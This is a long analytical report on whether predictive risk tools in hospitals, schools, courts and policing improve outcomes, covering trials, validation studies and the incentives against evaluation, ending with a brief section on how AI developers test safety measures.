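Perdomo and colleagues also found that information about students' schools and districts could direct help about as efficiently as a score for each student, because dropout is concentrated in certain places. Suppose the state can afford tutoring for 100 students. At one school with 100 students, 40 will drop out, and at another only 5 will. Tutoring everyone at the first school reaches 40 of the 45 future dropouts. A perfect score for each student would reach only five more, and a realistic one would probably add fewer, because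 it would miss some students at the first school.

The comparison covers who would get help but doesn't measure whether the help would work. Individual scores would also be more useful if the help were expensive, because tutoring the whole first school would include 60 students who would have graduated anyway. Struggling students at the second school would get no help. But a state that chose whole schools would not have to label any child as a likely dropout, and its staff would know where to send the tutors.

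## Evidence from hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis alert when University of Michigan researchers published an independent check of it in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The alert, which Epic sells with its electronic record software, scores each patient every 15 minutes. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The alert had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all patients.

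In this validation study, about 12% of the 6,971 patients with alerts had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of those with sepsis timely antibiotics. Only 183 patients with alerts had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late. These results suggest that few patients could have benefited from the alert.

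Epic's own figures were better partly because of how the company defined sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient has sepsis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate even if clinicians learn nothing new from it.

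AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis based on signs of infection and organ failure (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared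 with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites.

Michigan took part in this study too, which allows a rough comparison with 2021. With the cutoff set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version would flag about 19% of Michigan's patients, and only 13% of those flagged would have sepsis. It would catch nearly twice the share of cases caught in 2021 with about the same number of alerts, though the two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts.

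These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model can't score patients reliably that early without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not study the new version's effect on deaths and call for research on it.

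### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The best-known favorable study is of remote nurse monitoring at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California. Every hour, Kaiser's tool estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. An alert goes off when the risk reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients.

The alert goes to a nurse working remotely, not to ward staff. The remote nurse reads the patient's chart and, if the risk looks real, calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital who has no regular patients. That nurse examines the patient and contacts the doctor, who can start emergency treatment, arrange intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation.

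In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues studied the tool's introduction at 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays with the tool to 28,462 without it, all involving patients who reached the alert threshold. Patients at hospitals with the tool were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of reaching the threshold, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%. This equals about three deaths avoided for every 1,000 ward patients, including those who never reached the threshold.

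Thirty-day mortality is a patient outcome rather than a surrogate for one. It is also a better measure than in-hospital mortality, because a hospital can't lower it by discharging dying patients sooner.

The main weakness is that Kaiser randomized the order of adoption for only the first three hospitals and chose the rest for practical reasons. The comparison group also included everyone who reached the threshold in the year before the rollout, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other improvements over time. The SCREEN trial of electronic sepsis screening avoided much of this problem by randomizing the entire order of adoption (Critical Care Reviews).

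Patients who never reached the threshold provide a check. If Kaiser's hospitals had been improving survival generally, these patients should have benefited too, but their death rate barely changed (3% lower, with a range from 7% lower to 2% higher). Another hospital group's model failed the same check. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that deaths there fell significantly among patients with alerts, but also fell among patients without them. Staff training or a general focus on deterioration could explain both declines.

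Escobar and colleagues could not find the changes in treatment that saved lives. They found that vital-sign checks, therapies and care directives were much the same with and without the tool, so they can't rule out a broader change in hospital culture as the cause. If the alerts prevented three deaths per 1,000 patients, I would expect at least some sign of faster treatment.

### Comparing fast responses with slow ones

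TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, has a reputation for working where Epic's failed. The main study, published by Adams and colleagues in 2022, covered more than 590,000 patient visits. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the share of patients who died in the hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when alerts went unaddressed (*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*).

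The study measured deaths in the hospital, an outcome that matters, but it compared patients by how fast their clinicians responded. Both groups had the tool, so the result can't show how patients would have fared without it. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Suppose an alert has no effect, and 500 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while 500 have a confusing mix of illnesses and a 20% risk. Clinicians respond quickly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones.

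| Response | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three hours | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Later or never | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

The useless alert appears to cut the death rate by 4.2 percentage points. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences that were in the records.

A 2026 study of a cardiac arrest alert has the same weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* placed patients in the "AI-guided" group if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of an alert, and in the "usual care" group otherwise. The first group had 46% fewer cardiac arrests (range 12% to 80%) and 35% fewer deaths (2% to 68%). But if a patient's heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, the study would have counted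 that arrest in the usual care group.

A randomized trial in Thailand avoided this problem but measured a surrogate outcome, whether emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour. With a machine-learning alert, 68% did, compared with about 60% without it (*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*).

### Advice that doctors declined

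Daniel Byrne's group at Vanderbilt followed its own advice about trials when it tested a tool that predicts blood clots in hospitalized children. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 17,427 hospital stays that software randomly divided into two groups. In one group, a specialist reviewed children whose predicted risk reached 2.5% and advised their doctors to give a preventive blood thinner if it seemed safe. In the other, doctors worked without the score.

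The model predicted clots well, with an AUC of 0.80, but using it didn't reduce them. Scans confirmed clots in 0.9% of stays with the tool and 0.7% without it, a difference of 2.2 more clots per 1,000 stays, with a range from 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more. A clot is an illness rather than a surrogate for one, although scans found a few of these by accident.

Few of the high-risk children in the tool group received the drug because of the advice.

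| Step | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Model flagged the child as high risk | 974 |
| Specialist reviewed the case | 490 |
| Specialist recommended a blood thinner | 287 |
| Doctors gave it | 74 |

Doctors declined the advice in 74% of cases, and Walker and colleagues think this is the main reason the tool failed. But even full compliance probably would not have produced the fall of about 40% that they had planned the trial to detect. In their data, only 16 of the 77 clots in the tool group occurred in children whose doctors received a recommendation. If every doctor had agreed and the drug had always worked, it would have prevented about a fifth of the clots. Specialists reviewed cases only on working days, so they missed about half of the high-risk children.

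The doctors' caution may also have been reasonable. Some expected the child to go home soon, and others feared that the drug would cause bleeding. The trial did not confirm that the tool is safe and effective, although Vanderbilt University Medical Center says it did. None of the 74 treated children had a major bleed and three had minor ones, but with so few children, the true rate of major bleeding could still be as high as about 4%. Seven of the 74 developed clots despite the drug, possibly because the dose was too low.

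### Newer studies that counted deaths

One striking recent result comes from CONCERN, a tool that scans nurses' records for signs of worry. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to take extra measurements and write more comments. CONCERN turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, visible to the whole care team.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the system's icon or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients in units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of dying in the hospital, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 47%. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it.

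Those rates leave out some deaths because the analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and later died there, the death wasn't counted. Unplanned transfers were 25% more common with the tool (range 9% to 43%), so the analysis could have missed more deaths in that group. Suppose 300 patients die in each of two equal groups, 40 of them after a transfer in the group without the tool and 80 in the group with it. The analysis would count 260 deaths without the tool and 220 with it, a false reduction of 15%.

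The trial also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any such event. If the icon led doctors to discuss these orders earlier, the tool group's results would have left out more dying patients. The benefit may still be real, and counting all deaths among everyone admitted to each group of units would be a good test. These figures come from the 2024 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025, and a correction followed.

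Another randomized trial tested software that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors about patients at high risk of death. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients and met its primary outcome (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024)).

Combining trials has not settled the question. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, estimated that predictive alerts raised the odds of death by 22%, with an uncertainty range from a 39% reduction to more than a doubling. They had very low confidence in the estimate, which came from a network of six trials with 13,716 observations, far fewer than in CONCERN alone. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that alerts don't work.

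Nahass and colleagues studied a different Epic product, the Deterioration Index, at 11 hospitals in New Jersey's RWJBarnabas system. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the software automatically notifies the hospital's rapid response team. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in the hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. If the two periods had similar numbers of patients, the margin of error from chance alone on that 4.5-point fall would be only about one point either way.

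Other changes are therefore a bigger concern than chance. By the raw figures, the odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. The hospitals had also trained staff and changed how they responded, and the researchers credit the alerts and these changes together. Response teams saw 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, so the alerts probably did affect how staff acted.

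Studies of much simpler scores report similar improvements. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review, found that NEWS, a score nurses can calculate from vital signs, was associated with 21% lower odds of death (range 6% to 34%). Eight of the 11 studies behind that figure were uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons. Either simple and complex warnings help about equally, or the results of many of these studies reflect the same general improvement in hospital care.

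### Better predictions for the sickest patients

A Danish study in *The Lancet Digital Health* compared NEWS with a machine-learning model on records from about 2.1 million hospital visits. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that for every 10,000 patients, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths than NEWS did. Among patients whose NEWS score was already 7 or higher, it identified 78.1 more.

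The title of Yesil's article overstates this finding, because the study measured accuracy on past records and did not test whether the model helped anyone. The results do suggest where a trial would be most useful. A complex model can improve little on NEWS among patients who are very unlikely to die, but among the sickest it might predict about one more death for every 128 patients. Doctors may already be doing all they can for some of those people.

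### What the more successful tools had in common

The favorable studies suggest that an alert needs a defined response, staff with time to carry it out, and few false alarms.

| Tool | Who received the alert | Defined response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Remote nurses, then a response nurse | Yes | Fewer deaths; not randomized |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Yes | Fewer deaths; before-and-after study |
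| Vanderbilt | Specialist, who advised the child's doctors | Yes, but doctors could decline | No fall in clots; randomized |
| CONCERN | Whole care team | No | Fewer deaths counted; randomized |

Kaiser's results came from having remote nurses deal with false alarms, so that ward staff never saw most of them, rather than from unusually precise alerts. At Kaiser's threshold of 8%, about 11 of every 12 patients would not deteriorate within 12 hours. RWJBarnabas made its alerts less sensitive after early testing and sent them to response teams instead of bedside nurses (Becker's Hospital Review). With TREWS, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*).

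Since 2023, Singapore General Hospital has used a tool that predicts deaths and long intensive care stays after surgery. Thai (2026) reports from interviews that staff found the tool's instructions unclear, weren't sure who was responsible for acting on its predictions, and often treated it as a formality.

The exceptions make this explanation much less certain. CONCERN had the largest estimated effect on deaths, yet its hospitals kept their existing procedures and only added an icon. Vanderbilt had a specialist and a specific treatment, but no detectable reduction in clots. Health IT Answers discussed a Swiss trial of a readmission score that showed no benefit, even though it included a program of extra care. Escobar and colleagues cite a small randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

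None of these studies randomly varied the response while keeping the score the same. Hospitals that can pay for remote nurses probably differ from others in many ways that could affect deaths. A health system could test the explanation by giving every ward the same alerts and randomly choosing which wards also get a dedicated response nurse. It could test the model separately by giving a second set of wards the same nurses but having them respond to NEWS instead of the model's alerts.

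## Why agencies, vendors and regulators seldom ask for outcome evaluations

Some hospitals and courts have run randomized trials of their risk tools, but most institutions never do. One explanation is that evaluations are harder than they look, because they cost money, need many cases and take years. Another is that nobody with power over a tool gains from testing it. Money and technical help should produce more evaluations if difficulty is the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle is a lack of incentive, many institutions would turn down even a free evaluation.

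### How hard an evaluation is

Abulibdeh and colleagues counted the trials behind FDA-authorized AI devices and also described the barriers to running more. Researchers running a study at several hospitals have to fit it into ordinary clinical work, link the hospitals' different record systems, and train staff to use the device. Companies also update their software so often that the tested version may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. The paper doesn't measure how many trials each barrier has prevented.

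Randomized trials in courts are simpler to set up but slow to finish, because researchers must wait for criminal cases to close. In Iowa, Griffin and colleagues planned two years of randomization and two years of follow-up. By late 2018, only 4,266 of Polk County's 6,690 study cases and 234 of Linn County's 607 had ended. Cases that end quickly tend to involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records, so early results would not have applied to defendants in general. Dane County's trial of the PSA began in mid-2017, and its results came out in January 2024, more than six years later, which is longer than most elected officials' terms.

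Reformers sometimes underestimate how large a trial needs to be. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that every device should eventually go through a trial of at least 2,000 patients with outcomes such as death or readmission. If 5% of patients would die without the device, the usual sample-size formula implies that a trial with 1,000 patients per group could reliably detect only a fall of about 2.7 percentage points, which would mean preventing more than half of all deaths. A rule like this could therefore produce many null results for tools that work.

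Agencies create some of the obstacles themselves. Los Angeles police introduced Operation LASER, which targeted violent areas and repeat offenders, in one part of the city in 2011. They extended it to three more areas in 2015 and four more in each of the next three years, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The department chose the first three additional areas because they had just had a bad year for violent crime. Crime often falls after an unusually bad year anyway, so the program's effect was harder to measure than if the department had chosen the order at random.

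Drug companies face the same practical problems and often run much larger trials, because US law doesn't let them sell a new drug without evidence that it works. These problems alone can't explain why trials of medical software are rare. They may explain part of the gap, since a successful drug usually earns far more than a risk tool and its maker can afford a bigger trial.

### What a vendor gains from a trial

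Investors in health AI start-ups value a company mostly by milestones such as FDA clearance, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues, and insurers' payment rules reward clearance whether or not the device has improved anyone's health. A company that already has clearance can therefore lose more from a trial than it gains.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from a cleared product. A trial would cost $3 million. A good result would add $4 million in sales, a null result would lose $5 million, and the company puts the chance of a good result at 40%. The expected change in sales is:

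0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = −$1.4 million

The company would refuse this trial even if someone else paid for it. Now suppose insurers cover only products with a good trial result. The company then earns nothing without a trial and can expect 0.4 × $10 million − $3 million, or $1 million, with one, so the trial is worth running even though it costs the same as before.

These numbers are invented, and no study has measured how companies make this choice. Actual trials fit the incentive explanation fairly well. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, so they do pay for research, but most of those trials measured accuracy or another surrogate outcome. Such trials are less likely to make a product look bad, but they are also smaller and quicker, so they fit the difficulty explanation too.

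### What laws and regulators ask for

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of devices can reach hospitals without anyone testing whether the first one helped patients. The FDA requires clinical evidence for the highest-risk devices. For most AI software, its guidance recommends trials that follow patients forward in time but does not require them.

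Some hospital risk scores don't need FDA clearance. The agency's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, explains which software falls outside its device rules. One condition is that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it. This condition may be a reasonable way to limit harm, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether doctors who read the recommendation make better decisions.

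In criminal justice, official requirements usually stop at validation. Kentucky's 2011 law called for a validated tool. After a state commission recommended a list of validated tools, the Supreme Court of Ohio compiled the public material on pretrial tools around the country. The CSG Justice Center, which advises state governments, tells agencies that assess people after conviction to carry out a "local evaluation" of their tool, meaning a check that staff score people consistently and that the scores predict acceptably well. An official who follows this guideline could sincerely report that the tool had passed an evaluation.

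Validation can also lead mainly to more validation. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) found that the PSA predicted missed court dates poorly. It made five recommendations, none of which was to compare results with and without the tool. They included validating the tool again with more data and a more representative sample, and monitoring how often staff override it, which would at least show whether it affects decisions.

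Newer AI rules require more paperwork and monitoring, but not a comparison group. A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its expected benefits and monitor it afterwards. It doesn't cover the county courts and local police forces that use many risk tools. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and subject to human oversight. Its main requirements for uses such as policing and education were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Canada's directive on automated decisions comes closest to requiring an outcome evaluation, because federal departments must publish information on how effectively a system meets its program's goals, but a department could probably satisfy that with a before-and-after comparison.

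The US government has reduced its support for this kind of research. In early 2025 it cancelled contracts worth about $900 million at the Education Department's research arm, and the Justice Department ended hundreds of grants, some of them for research. These cuts have probably made new evaluations of school and police tools less likely, but the shortage of studies began earlier. Megan Stevenson had already found very few on court tools in 2018.

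### How Chicago's police answered a null result

An agency can get credit for a risk tool as soon as it adopts one. In August 2016, RAND published its null result on Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence. The Chicago Police Department replied the same month with *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), which described the model as one of the first of its kind in the country and mentioned demonstrations the department had given to other police forces.

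The department accepted that its first few months of visits to people on the list had no proven benefit. But it called the findings "no longer relevant" because RAND had studied Version 1 of the model and officers were now using Version 5, which was more than three times as accurate. This reply was about validation, although RAND's finding was about outcomes and RAND had not said that the model predicted badly.

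The reply was partly fair, because software does change during evaluations. But the department then had an unusually good opportunity to test the new version. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. That was enough time for a one-year study of an unchanged version. The department also had federal money intended partly for evaluating Version 5 and an existing contract with RAND. Yet neither the department nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 through 5.

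Chicago's case counts against the explanation that evaluations are rare because they are difficult, since the city had the money, the partner and the time. But it doesn't prove that officials were avoiding bad news. The department was so disorganized that it might have failed to evaluate the tool without anyone deciding not to. The Inspector General also found that the department had written training material for commanders only for Version 3, and two commanders knew of no formal training. One commander guessed that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, when the department had confirmed gang membership for 16.3%.

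The disorganization also made it harder to study the scores' effects later. Any officer could look up a score, and the department didn't monitor who used the scores or why, so researchers would have had few records to work from.

### The Arnold Foundation's report on Kentucky

A funder that has paid for a tool wants other places to adopt it, and early reports of success help persuade them. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) covered 56,866 Kentucky defendants whom police booked and courts released between July and December 2013. Compared with the previous four years, the share of defendants released rose from 68% to 70%, while the share of released defendants arrested again before trial fell from 10% to 8.5%. The foundation called this 15% fall in pretrial crime "truly remarkable" and said that judges had achieved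 it by using the tool along with their own discretion.

Chance can't explain a fall of 1.5 percentage points among so many defendants. But the foundation counted too soon, when only 83% of the new cases had closed, compared with 97% of the earlier ones.

A defendant whose case stays open for a year has more time to be rearrested than one whose case ends in a month, and a new arrest can prolong a case. Unfinished cases therefore tend to include more rearrests than finished ones. In the invented example below, defendants behave the same way in both periods, and researchers count rearrests only in closed cases.

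| | Earlier period | PSA period |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested by the time every case ends | 100 | 100 |
| Cases closed when researchers count | 970 | 830 |
| Rearrests in closed cases | 94 | 70 |
| Apparent rearrest rate | 9.7% | 8.4% |

Crime appears to fall by 13%, although nothing has changed. The example assumes that defendants in the slowest 17% of cases are about twice as likely to be rearrested as the others. If the real difference was smaller, the bias was also smaller.

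The foundation knew about the problem. A footnote says that "a small number" of cases remained open and that the final reduction would probably be between 10% and 15%. The headline used the top of that range, and 17% of cases were still open, which is more than "a small number" suggests.

Waiting for every case to close would have corrected the count, but the comparison with the four earlier years would still have been flawed because those years mix two sets of bail rules. They ran from July 2009 to June 2013, and Kentucky's law on risk assessment and release took effect halfway through. Judges had also been using another risk tool, so even a perfect before-and-after comparison would mostly have measured the effect of replacing one tool with another.

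The findings spread despite these weaknesses. The International Association of Chiefs of Police wrote in *Reducing Crime and Unnecessary Detention* that it was "very pleased and supportive" of them. It repeated the foundation's statement that defendants with the PSA's violence flag were 17 times as likely as others to be arrested for a violent crime. That figure concerns the flag's accuracy. Of the flagged defendants, 8.6% were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 0.5% of the rest.

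The Laura and John Arnold Foundation later withdrew the Kentucky report and also had to correct a second success story. Its *New Data From Ohio Validates PSA Impact* announced that Lucas County had raised the share of defendants released without posting bail from 14% to almost 28%, while pretrial crime fell and more people came to court. A notice on the article now says that it relied on results that "could not be reproduced" and that an independent analysis has replaced them.

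The foundation both publicized early results and paid for studies that could contradict them. It engaged the Harvard researchers who ran the trials in Iowa, and it supported Dane County's. The two aims conflicted in Iowa, where the foundation asked for a report at the end of the first year. The researchers agreed but warned that the data would be too thin, and when they delivered the report they declined to endorse its numbers.

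### What the exceptions shared

In Dane County, the foundation paid for two clerks to prepare the assessments, as part of a $167,000 pilot that the county board approved in 2016 (The Madison Times' *Dane County Board Moves to Reform Criminal Justice System* (2016)). Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial.

Local officials in the county also wanted an answer. In the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), council chair Carlo Esqueda explained that nationally recommended practices could have unforeseen local results unless someone tested them. Esqueda also ran the clerk's office that produced the printouts, so the person responsible for the daily work supported the study. Griffin and colleagues called the county's commitment to such testing "admirable, and rare."

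Funding and a research partner aren't enough to ensure a rigorous evaluation. Iowa had the same funder and researchers as Dane County, but its trial lasted less than a year. Chicago had a federal grant and RAND as its partner. The federal program behind Operation LASER in Los Angeles required each police force to choose a research partner, but the firm chosen there helped design LASER, which gave it a reason to hope LASER worked.

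The difference between Dane County and Iowa may have more to do with who could stop the trial. Iowa's pilot needed the cooperation of state agencies, so the governor could end it, and the state's bail bond companies stood to lose business if more people were released without paying. Wisconsin has no bail bond industry. Two places are too few to show that this was the deciding factor, but the comparison suggests that a trial needs protection from people who don't want to wait for its results.

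### What happened to the tools afterwards

In December 2019, Dane County announced that court officials would receive the PSA in every eligible case from January 3 (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The county had finished enrolling cases in its trial, but the results were still four years away. It could have withheld the tool in all cases until then, or continued the trial to gain statistical power. Instead it made the tool routine, so acting on a null result would mean taking away something people were used to.

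The county disclosed the result. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *A Renewed Vision for the Future* quoted the researchers' conclusion that the PSA had "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements." The council's *Pretrial Services Subcommittee* (2025), a summary of that subcommittee's work, states that the tool had no effect. This is some evidence against the idea that agencies avoid evaluations because a null result would disgrace them.

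The finding seems to have changed little, however. The council was on hiatus for more than a year for lack of staff, and its subcommittees could not meet. In 2026, Dane County Pretrial Services still stated on its website that judges received every PSA report. It also wrote that the tool "reliably predicts" missed court dates and new crimes, although the researchers had thought poor prediction was a likely reason for the null result. The department mentioned the Harvard study there but not its result. It also used PSA scores to help decide how often people had to report to a social worker.

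The county may have good reasons to keep the tool, since the trial found no harm and a court might reasonably keep scores it finds convenient if they cost little. In February 2026, *Dane County Selected for Strategic Pretrial Planning Project* (Dane County Executive's Office, 2026) announced a year of expert help in reviewing the pretrial system, with a possible research partnership with the University of Notre Dame. The help comes from APPR, an initiative that promotes the PSA with the Arnold organization's support. Dane County was one of eight local jurisdictions chosen, so reporting a null result evidently did not prevent its selection.

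Iowa decided to end its pilot before it had any usable results. Republican lawmakers voted in 2018 to end it immediately. One of them, Gary Worthan, worried that people accused of major crimes would go free and objected that legislators could not see how the program worked (Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018)). Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed that provision but ordered state agencies to stop taking part at the end of the year. The tool would stay suspended until someone had analyzed the pilot's data, but ending the pilot meant there would never be enough data.

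In 2019, Iowa barred courts from using the PSA in pretrial release decisions unless the legislature authorized it. A conservative group that supported the tool had looked for evidence to save it, but the Harvard trial was unfinished, and this became an argument against the tool. The group's state director said that the study had "failed to provide that data."

*Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*, an article on the political blog Bleeding Heartland, blames the bail bond industry. The state's largest bail bond company hired lobbyists before the 2018 session, and its owner gave $28,050 to Republican legislators' campaigns that year. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the donations don't show why legislators voted as they did.

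In Chicago, the department retired its model in November 2019. A spokesman told the Daily Herald that it made the decision after RAND reviewed the program that year, which makes this the best candidate for a decision driven by an evaluation. But the department would have struggled to continue the program even after a favorable review, because the federal grant had ended in September, it had no plan to pay for the program afterwards, and it had never received a copy of the algorithm from the university that built it.

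After a public meeting in July 2018, the Los Angeles police commission asked its inspector general to review Operation LASER and the crime-forecasting software PredPol. The inspector general found that crime had generally fallen as police presence rose, with mixed results in individual areas and periods. He couldn't separate the programs' effects from other influences on crime, and warned against drawing strong conclusions. UCLA graduate students urged commissioners to disregard favorable research on PredPol because one of the software's creators had conducted it (Courthouse News). The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, and its chief cited cost during the pandemic (The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020)).

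Oregon stopped using its child protection tool in 2022, after news reports about racial disparities in the scores of Allegheny County's similar tool. Two years later, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Allegheny's tool had narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Oregon had dropped its own tool without finding out whether it had the same effect.

| Tool | Evidence about outcomes | Decision | Main reason given |
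|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, Dane County | Trial found no detectable effect | Kept | Predicts risk reliably |
| PSA, Iowa | Trial unfinished | Barred in 2019 | Lack of transparency |
| Risk list, Chicago | No detectable effect from first version | Ended in 2019 | RAND's later review |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Inconclusive | Ended in 2020 | Cost |
| Child protection tool, Oregon | No published trial | Ended in 2022 | Racial fairness |

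Only one tool in the table went through a completed randomized trial in the place where officials were deciding its future. The trial found no benefit, and that tool is the only one still in use. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often evaluations matter. But they suggest that an official who commissions an evaluation can't count on it to settle a tool's future.

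### An advocate changes sides

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore nonprofit, spent years urging courts to replace cash bail with risk tools and helped the tools spread to most states (Simonite (2020), *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't*). It reversed its position in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) said that the tools rest on data shaped by structural racism and deepen inequity "regardless of their science, brand, or age."

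No trial could refute the objection in that form, but the institute also cited results. It had expected risk tools to get more people out of jail. Some places that adopted them did release many more people, but many others did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute concluded that success had depended on a local commitment to jailing fewer people, not on the tool. It based this causal claim on experience in places that had changed several things at once.

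The reversal came before the main results from Dane County and Utah. If the institute had asked for trials when it began promoting the tools, it might have learned much sooner that judges often ignore them. The institute says civil rights groups, researchers and people with experience of the system raised concerns roughly three years before the reversal, but that it was too focused on fighting cash bail to listen.

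### How to tell the explanations apart

Good evaluations are slow and often too small because they are difficult to do. But difficulty doesn't explain why Los Angeles didn't randomize its rollout order, or why Chicago left a version of its tool untested for more than two years when it had money and a partner available. Incentives or indifference fit those cases better, though no one has directly tested either that explanation or the one based on difficulty.

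A foundation or government could test whether cost and lack of expertise are the main reasons agencies seldom ask for outcome evaluations. It could offer a free evaluation, with outside staff to handle the data, to a randomly chosen half of a group of agencies about to adopt a risk tool. Cost and expertise would be the main barriers if most of those agencies accepted and few of the others arranged their own evaluations, but not if most refused the offer.

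A second random draw could test whether fear of a null result keeps agencies from agreeing to evaluations. Among agencies offered a free evaluation, some would be randomly chosen to also receive a written promise that their funding would continue whatever the study found. If those agencies accepted much more often than the others, fear of losing money was part of the problem.

Vendors' responses to rule changes would provide evidence about why they seldom run trials. For example, an insurer might begin to pay more for devices with proven benefits to patients. If companies then started trials they had called impractical, the practical barriers must have been possible to overcome. If they withdrew their products instead, the trials may have cost more than the tools could earn.

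Research groups could provide some evidence now by publishing how many agencies have turned down a funded evaluation and the reasons they gave. Iowa, Utah and Dane County are known because they agreed to be evaluated.

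## What this record implies for evidence about AI safety measures

An AI company could run a randomized trial more easily than almost any court or hospital. Its software already controls what each account receives, so it could turn on a new filter for a random half of its users without having to train clinical staff or persuade judges. But much of what companies publish about their AI safety measures, such as model training, filters, monitoring and usage limits, comes from tests they run before release.

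### What a system card measures

Developers usually publish a system card, a long document of test results, when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the model alone, as outside programmers can use it, and with the instructions it adds on its chat site.

| Test | Model alone | With chat site instructions |
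|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer to a harmful request | 94.7% | 99.5% |
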